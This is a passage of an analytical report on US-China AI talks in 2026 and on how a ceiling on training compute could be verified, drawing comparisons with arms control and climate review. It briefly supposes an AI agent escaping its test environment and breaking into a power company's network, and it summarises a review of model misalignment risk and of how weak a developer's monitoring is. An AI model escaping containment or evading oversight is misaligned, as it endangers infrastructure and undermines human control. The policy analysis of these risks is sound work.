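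| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | Human control of AI, including in military decisions according to Washington | Hardly ever | None announced |

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), published by the technology news site The Next Web. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, counted "few major new deals" of any kind. A Chinese account, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), was more positive and credited the summit with helping to make the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. Both accounts could be right, since leaders can agree to take a subject seriously without promising anything. The two countries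 held a dialogue on AI in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed an AI alert system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was very important, but he presented the idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Todd Stern had also asked China for transparency in 2009, but he wanted regular reports and the right to question them, while Bessent wanted warnings of serious incidents.

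China did not immediately answer the proposal, which Xinhua left out of its report on the Manhattan talks, though it listed AI among the subjects. Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, China had agreed to an incident channel. The White House, which calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's one-page statement described the same two things, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments' accounts matched better than they had after the 2022 audit agreement.

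Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Suppose an AI agent in a Chinese laboratory gets out of its test environment and breaks into the network of an American power company. The Americans will probably notice the intrusion and may take it for an attack by the Chinese military. Beijing has a good reason to use the channel, because a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. If the agent breaks into a Chinese company's network instead, Washington may never find out, and Beijing has little reason to report an embarrassing failure. If the Americans do find out, Beijing can still argue that the event was too small to count as an incident.

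The channel is therefore most likely to work for incidents that the other side would have noticed anyway. It resembles the air stations that traced CFC-11, which could detect the gas only after it had escaped. The Copenhagen Accord went further, because China had to report regularly whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Bessent's proposal, as Stanciuc describes it, did not include inspections, so the weakness of the channel doesn't show that China refused anything stronger. In 2026 neither country has promised to limit anything that an inspector could count, whereas in 2009 both had announced numerical targets before their leaders argued over who would check them.

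The Americans also withheld a concession that might have persuaded China to be more open. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc describes as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. In 2009, Stern had similarly ruled out public money for China before asking it to accept review. This time the Americans asked for so little that China could agree without getting anything in return.

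Washington and Beijing scheduled another exchange on AI for November. The Korea Times thought the White House probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, while the Chinese statement referred to a dialogue specifically on AI. Neither Bessent's nor Xinhua's description of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a session of the dialogue.

One small promise from Washington was easy to check. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Two months later, Xinhua's English report from Shenzhen used that term when reporting Trump's remarks but "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. The name is unimportant, but the difference means that either the two sides had understood the agreement differently or China had already stopped following it.

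### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing it in three ways. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

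The first version is much broader than the other two. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would violate it but probably not the others, because an attack on one truck is hardly a major operation. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". An officer who approves a computer's list of fifty targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision, though perhaps not in the way the public would expect.

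The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two countries had agreed, and does not mention weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Bessent nor Xinhua used that phrase. The evidence for the military commitment is therefore mainly one American official's statement in a television interview.

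Even if Xi did make the commitment, the United States would have trouble telling whether China was keeping it. Radar can detect a missile launch, but not whether an officer or a computer program made the decision. An inspector would need records from inside the command system, which armed forces guard more closely than almost anything else. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work more than a week after the meeting. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

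### Where the two governments stand on outside oversight

American officials have bluntly opposed international control of AI. After the Washington summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan reported that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that his country opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

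These statements are about global rules, but two countries can check each other without such rules. American inspectors, for example, read Chinese audit papers under an agreement between the two governments. Kratsios's words don't rule out a similar deal on AI. But the same administration has ordered the United States out of the climate convention and stopped filing the emissions inventories that the convention requires, so it would probably be wary of any arrangement that let foreigners question American conduct.

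China sounds far more welcoming. Xi called for keeping AI under human control at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The phrase had already appeared in China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which also supports talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. In the initiative, China calls on countries that supply AI products abroad to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws. It also calls for AI systems that people can review and monitor, but does not propose that foreigners review systems in China.

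A change in diplomatic wording suggests the same thing. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the White House had changed this to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", a phrase Xi also used in Shenzhen. "Respect" is vague, but the rules for reviewing China's emissions also had to respect its sovereignty, which helped keep the reviews gentle.

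The two countries have partly exchanged the positions they held in 2009, when Washington wanted more international scrutiny and Beijing wanted less. That does not mean China would now accept inspectors. Beijing risks little by calling for global governance while Washington is certain to refuse it. China may also expect to gain from common rules because it is behind in the technology. Bessent thought its chipmakers were "probably many years behind". An offer to open particular laboratories or data centers to foreigners would be better evidence that China would accept inspection, but neither the Washington nor the Shenzhen statements contain one.

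### Whether the United States would admit inspectors

An agreement on AI would have to apply to American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. Reciprocity was a very small concession for the United States in the audit agreement, because Chinese regulators have few American auditors to inspect. It would be a much bigger concession in AI, because the United States is ahead and has more to lose if an inspector learns how a company trains its models.

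After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers. In the week of the meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict advanced chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. An administration that objects to Chinese companies renting American chips in a third country is unlikely to welcome Chinese officials into the laboratories where American companies develop their best models.

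The United States does accept foreign inspectors in other fields. The chemical weapons treaty covers its chemical plants as well as China's, and Kerry reminded delegates in Copenhagen that nuclear arms agreements already required openness. But when Congress passed the law implementing the chemical weapons treaty in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. If the United States insisted on a similar exemption for AI, China could claim one too, and each would probably use it for the sites that most worried the other.

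Given its stated policy, Washington would almost certainly refuse to admit Chinese inspectors today. It might admit a neutral body bound by strict secrecy rules, but it has shown no public interest in one.

### The auditors that American companies will hire

The United States has made some progress on checks at home. On 29 September, a few days after Xi's visit, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

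The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, another Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post, reported that each company then committed to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December. By the same day, the companies are to announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". They promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

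Under this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The standards are also "internal", so one company could adopt stricter ones than another, and an auditor could truthfully report that a lenient company had met its own rules. The pledges remain voluntary. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

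Like the domestic verification that the Copenhagen Accord prescribed for climate actions China took without international support, the arrangement leaves the checking to people at home and gives a rival no access. But the Accord assigned the work to national authorities and required China to report the results abroad. The American companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors, and the published commitments do not require them to show the findings to another government. In 2009 the United States thought domestic checks of China's emissions were too weak, and the checks it has arranged for its own AI companies are weaker in both respects.

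The audit dispute makes the comparison even more awkward. Luckin Coffee also had an auditor, and Washington spent more than a decade insisting that an independent regulator had to inspect such auditors' records. The White House has not announced a regulator to do the same for AI auditors. If it created one, China would still have no access, but an American official could at least tell Beijing what the auditors had examined, without relying on the companies alone.

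## How checking limits on AI differs from checking emissions

A limit on the computing power used to train an AI model would give inspectors something to count, unlike the agreements that Trump and Xi announced in 2026. Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips, often thousands of them running together for months in a data center. They call this processing power "compute", and training runs that use more of it have generally produced more capable models. If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling for the compute in any single training run, each government would want to know whether the other country's developers were staying below it.

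### What an inspector would have to establish

Inspectors could estimate compute in much the same way that statisticians estimate a power station's emissions from the coal it burns. They would multiply four figures:

compute = number of chips × operations per second at full speed × share of full speed achieved × seconds of use

As a hypothetical example, suppose the ceiling is 10²⁶ operations, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. One chip then performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run reaches the ceiling after about 69 million chip-hours. A data center with 100,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days.

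*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that developers used the declared chips as they said they did, and that nobody is training a model on chips that the government has not declared. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so inspectors could ignore smaller-scale work.

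### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a well-funded government is trying to break the rules. They recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centers, which may be hard to find. Advanced chips are easier to follow because they pass through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would visit each declared data center, count its chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Someone would also have to monitor the factories that make new chips and guard against smuggling. The visits require no new technology, so governments could start them as soon as they agreed to let inspectors in.

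Chips might eventually report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time the reply, and a fast reply would show that the chip was close to the server that sent the message. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so this method needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

Deciding which data centers are small enough for inspectors to ignore is harder. With no limits in force, developers will probably do their largest training runs in a few huge data centers. A government that wanted to exceed a limit might spread the work over many smaller ones, and Scher and Thiergart think even groups of about 5,000 chips could matter. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that distributed training will work well. If it does, inspectors would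 have to visit small data centers too, and more companies would have to let them in.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion. Some, such as satellites and spies, need little or none. Others need the country's permission, and others need special rules for hardware. According to Harack and colleagues, methods in the first group can show roughly what a country is doing, such as how much it is investing in data centers and electricity. They cannot reliably show what the chips inside are calculating, which a verifier would need to know to check compliance with a compute ceiling.

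### Accounting for the chip-hours

Once inspectors know how many chips a data center has, they can calculate the most work it could have done. Our data center with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its operator declares jobs that used 200 million of them, and inspectors confirm those declarations, 16 million chip-hours are left unaccounted for. That is far too few for a training run above the ceiling, which would need 69 million. But five such data centers would have 80 million unaccounted for between them, enough for that run if they could work together. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unaccounted-for chip-hours across the whole country.

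Confirming the declarations is the difficult part. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs and check whether the results matched. They would need a data center that both governments trusted not to leak the developer's code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A secure device beside each chip could check the chip's work against the declared job without showing anyone the code. It would save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the job and report only whether they matched. A protective casing could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

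Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do, which would leave less to confirm. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. An operator could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. These groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to inspect and monitor the cables but would not need to see any code.

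People who work on AI are another source of information. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could agree to protect and reward those who report a breach. Neither method needs new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that success depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. An engineer who reports a secret government project to foreigners also needs protection from that government, which would be hard to count on in either country.

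| Method | What it could show | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Large data centers and their power supply, occasionally secret plans | Yes, with uncertain results |
| Counting chips on site | How much compute a country has declared | Yes, if inspectors get access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared projects, false declarations | Yes, with uncertain results |
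| Slow links between groups of chips | That the chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | Nearly, with small changes to existing equipment |
| Rerunning sample jobs | Whether declarations are true | No, it needs research and a trusted data center |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | No, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside chips | The most detailed picture of what chips did | Partly, but strong protection may require replacing chips |

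Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules about data center computations today, but that governments could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but they think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, because physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Both could be right, because a government can make up for immature technology by admitting more inspectors, if it is willing to let them see more.

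Interest in verifying limits on AI has grown in 2026. The US think tank IFP reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants Washington to use its new dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which American, Chinese and European researchers published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, a claim that no training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations can be checked, unlike a promise to keep AI under human control. The paper groups verification methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and calls for research on them that both countries can trust.

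### Tonnes of gas and runs of computation

The estimate of compute looks like an emissions estimate, but the two tasks differ in most other ways.

| | Greenhouse gas emissions | A compute ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors measure | Tonnes of gas, mostly calculated from fuel use | Operations, calculated from chips and running time |
| Where they have to look | The whole economy, including power stations, vehicles and farms | Data centers with advanced chips, possibly including small ones |
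| What the environment records | Gas in the air, though carbon dioxide is hard to trace to its source | Heat and electricity use, but not the calculation |
| When a breach pays off | Gradually, through cheaper energy | Within months, when training ends |
| What an inspector learns | Fuel and industrial statistics | Possibly training methods, computing capacity and military work |

Limits on AI are easier to check than limits on emissions in one respect, because there are fewer sites to inspect. Inspectors could in principle visit every large data center, but they could not visit every source of carbon dioxide in China.

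A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, a ceiling on training compute would permit models it previously ruled out, and the two governments would have to negotiate a lower one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, with no new training run. Inspectors might then confirm that both countries were obeying the ceiling even though it no longer did much to limit what their models could do.

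Emissions also leave evidence that people can re-examine. Air samples exposed the banned production of CFC-11, and Chinese statisticians corrected their coal figures years later. A finished training run leaves no gas to sample, and its operator can delete the logs. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore have to record evidence while the chips were running, with cameras, sensors or logs that nobody can secretly alter. If they installed the equipment a year late, they could not recover the evidence from that year.

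Delay also matters more for AI than for emissions. Foreign governments questioned China about its 2012 emissions in December 2018, which was slow but bearable for a problem that builds up over decades. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can quickly copy to another site. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it catches a training run only after the model has been trained and copied.

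### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model in which one state can secretly arm and another tries to watch it. For an agreement to hold, inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state decides against it, but they must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

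Without that tension, inspections are harmless and their model always produces an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat. The suspected state could admit more inspectors until it had no realistic chance of hiding anything, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. But the evidence of compliance is often kept near other secrets, which inspections could expose.

The history they describe supports this. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their large warships because spies could see a battleship during the years it took to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections. Britain opposed these because its stocks of war material were so low that its navy chief spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and inspections would have shown the French how little Britain could do to protect them. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept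 obstructing inspectors, because the office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein from assassins. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

The United States and the Soviet Union did find a way to inspect each other's missile production. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The devices that researchers want to attach to AI chips are meant to show whether a computation is banned without revealing the details of permitted ones.

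The arms races in which Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of them. Other scholars put more weight on domestic opponents of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that these opponents are hard to satisfy only because strict inspections are usually so risky, which is plausible but would be difficult to prove.

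Checking emissions posed a fairly small security risk. Foreign experts who studied China's coal statistics would not have gained a military advantage, though a bad finding might have helped Washington justify tariffs. AI data centers are more sensitive. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how cooperation suffers when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Daley takes up the paper's contrast between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognize, and biotechnology, where the same tank might hold beer, vaccine or a weapon. He places AI between them because a data center is as visible as a missile silo, but its chips may switch from commercial to intelligence work within a day.

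Better technology may not ease the problem. Daley points out that even repeated simple reports that a data center is complying could reveal how often a company runs experiments and when its equipment breaks down, especially to a rival whose AI systems can combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected country might respond by sharing less, which would make the other side less certain of compliance and lead it to demand more access. Daley wants the parties to test in advance what each monitoring method leaks, and to let the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. He accepts that this would reduce leaks but not stop them.

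### How likely detection has to be

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the two requirements work together. It is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model.

Suppose a government gains *g* if it breaks the ceiling unseen and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating brings an average gain of (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*. The average gain falls to zero or below when

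*p* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*)

If a government gains 10 from an undetected breach and loses 30 when caught, inspectors need a 25% chance of catching the breach to cancel the expected gain. If the government loses nothing when caught, they need a 100% chance, and even then it would be no worse off for cheating.

Now suppose that the agreement is worth 12 to the country under inspection, and that it can choose among these arrangements:

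| Inspection | Chance of catching a breach | Security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 10% | 0 |
| Chip counts and interviews | 30% | 4 |
| Full access to code and logs | 80% | 20 |

If the required chance of detecting a breach is 25%, the middle option is sufficient, and its security loss is smaller than the value of the agreement. But if a breach would bring a gain of 90 instead of 10, the required chance rises to 75%. Only full access meets that requirement, and its security loss of 20 would leave the country better off with no agreement. A device that gave inspectors the same 80% chance of detection with a security loss of 8 would make the agreement possible again, which is the main argument for spending money on such devices now.

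The formula also assumes that a cheater who gets caught loses the gain. If inspectors find the breach only after the government has trained and copied its model, the government keeps the gain, and the required probability of detection becomes *g* ÷ *L*. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, that is 33%. With a gain of 90 and a loss of 30, even certain detection would not deter the breach, because the gain exceeds the loss. Early detection can therefore matter more than a high rate of detection.

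A state caught cheating can suffer a loss without being fined. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the injured state punishes cheating by ending the agreement or taking damaging action of its own. With AI, the injured state might resume its own large training runs. This would worry a government that valued the agreement, but much less if that government expected its illegal model to give it a lasting lead.

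The Copenhagen Accord had no formal penalty for cheating. If we set *L* at zero, only certain detection would have made cheating unprofitable. Getting caught would have been embarrassing, but if we value that embarrassment at 2 against a gain of 10, deterrence would still have required an 83% chance of detection. The stricter verification that the United States wanted in 2009 would therefore have done little to deter a Chinese government determined to cheat.

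But China probably had little to gain from cheating, because its target followed from its existing policies and it wanted more efficient industry anyway. When *g* is close to zero, the required probability is too. Review under the Accord mostly served to reassure other governments and American senators. A compute ceiling that held back a country's best developers would be much more tempting to break.

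### Three inspections or seven

Real governments don't agree on a figure for *g* or *L*, so they argue over the inspections themselves. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in the early 1960s, Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three visits a year were enough and that more would be spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

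The proposed number of inspections changed repeatedly. In August 1960 Moscow offered three while the United States suggested 20, and in November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. On 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept inspections. He believed he was agreeing to an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten, in an informal conversation without an interpreter.

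By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections a year, while the Soviets would accept two or three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that Washington believed the Soviets could hide underground tests below five kilotons, though progress in seismology had already made some people doubt that inspections were necessary. In April the American and British ambassadors took a compromise to Khrushchev. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month, described it as 30 inspections over seven years. The American figure would have meant 49 over that period and the higher Soviet figure 21, so the West had moved more than halfway.

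On 2 July 1963, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts, Khrushchev suggested a narrower ban that would avoid the question of inspections. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, he refused any inspections. Ten days later the negotiators initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could be detected from outside the testing country. The treaty permitted underground tests, and by August the American government was preparing more powerful ones.

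Daley notes that no technical expert had produced either number of inspections, three or seven. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. The difference between them probably mattered less than it seemed. As a rough calculation, if there were fifty ambiguous tremors a year and one was a bomb, three random inspections would find it 6% of the time and seven would find it 14%. Inspectors would do far better if they could pick the most suspicious tremors, so the rules for choosing sites mattered at least as much as the number of visits.

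Two governments that cannot agree on access to AI data centers might limit only what they can see from outside, such as the construction of very large ones. Such an agreement could still be useful, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was in ending most of the fallout from American and Soviet nuclear tests. But developers could continue their work in smaller data centers, just as the superpowers continued testing underground.

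### What outsiders miss when a company withholds evidence

AI companies already limit what friendly reviewers can publish. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, issued a report on the risks its models posed. It asked METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to review the section that concluded there was a low risk of a model causing catastrophic harm by acting against its developers' intentions.

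Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". From the unpublished examples, they concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than an outsider would think from the public evidence.

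Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access, relying entirely on Anthropic's own report without inspecting its systems. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The equivalent in the climate talks would be experts analyzing a country's submission from their desks, with the country able to veto their findings.

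A second review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had much better access than the first review allowed. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could at least tell readers that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it.

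The transparency–security trade-off arose here between an American company and an American reviewer it had invited. Anthropic's stated reason would apply even more strongly to a Chinese inspector. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying, and METR's second review came fairly close to that. The arrangement works only if both sides trust the third party. A Chinese official who read METR's conclusions without the evidence would have to trust an American organization. American officials would probably not accept a redacted Chinese review of a Chinese laboratory.

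### Arms control or climate as the guide

Much of the writing on AI verification takes arms control as its model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviewed three types of nuclear agreements and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI development would be no harder than problems that nuclear negotiators had already solved. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology made nuclear cooperation possible between countries that did not trust each other. The comparison fits a compute ceiling in the ways that matter most, because a rival can gain a military advantage by cheating, inspections could expose secrets, and each side would expect the other to use what it learned.

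Daley also draws on arms control, but thinks the comparison works only for inspection methods, not for strategy. Some nuclear agreements lasted partly because both superpowers accepted that neither could win a nuclear war or stay far ahead. A country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has much less reason to accept a limit, or even to tell its rival what it is doing. Daley's test case is therefore a more modest agreement in which each country declares its largest training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. This agreement is meant to prevent surprises and doesn't require either side to stop training.

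The case for learning from climate policy is that countries share some of AI's dangers. A model that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it as well as others, so a government has its own reasons to prevent that, much as China had its own reasons to burn coal more efficiently. Such a government might accept regular reporting and foreign questions even without penalties, and its officials would get better at compiling the information, as China's did with their climate reports. For safety practices that no country gains much by neglecting, the climate process is a reasonable precedent and much easier to follow than missile inspections.

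*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building a partial system early, with legal powers and precedents that governments can quickly extend when they find the political will. Climate negotiators did something similar, starting with weak reviews and tightening them later. Vaynman has since found that states which had relied on informal understandings sometimes turn to lightly monitored agreements when domestic politics becomes uncertain, while states that expected deception may take a chance on intensive verification. The American and Chinese understandings on AI are informal, but each government also expects the other to deceive it, so either finding could apply to the two countries.

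Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to verify the treaty that banned all nuclear tests, and China filed its first report under the Paris rules fifteen years after Copenhagen. Over periods this long, advances in training methods would almost certainly make any compute ceiling obsolete several times. Daley suggests that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies start testing monitoring systems now, before negotiators commit to positions that the tests might contradict. The tests would run in short cycles, and separately in each country if necessary.
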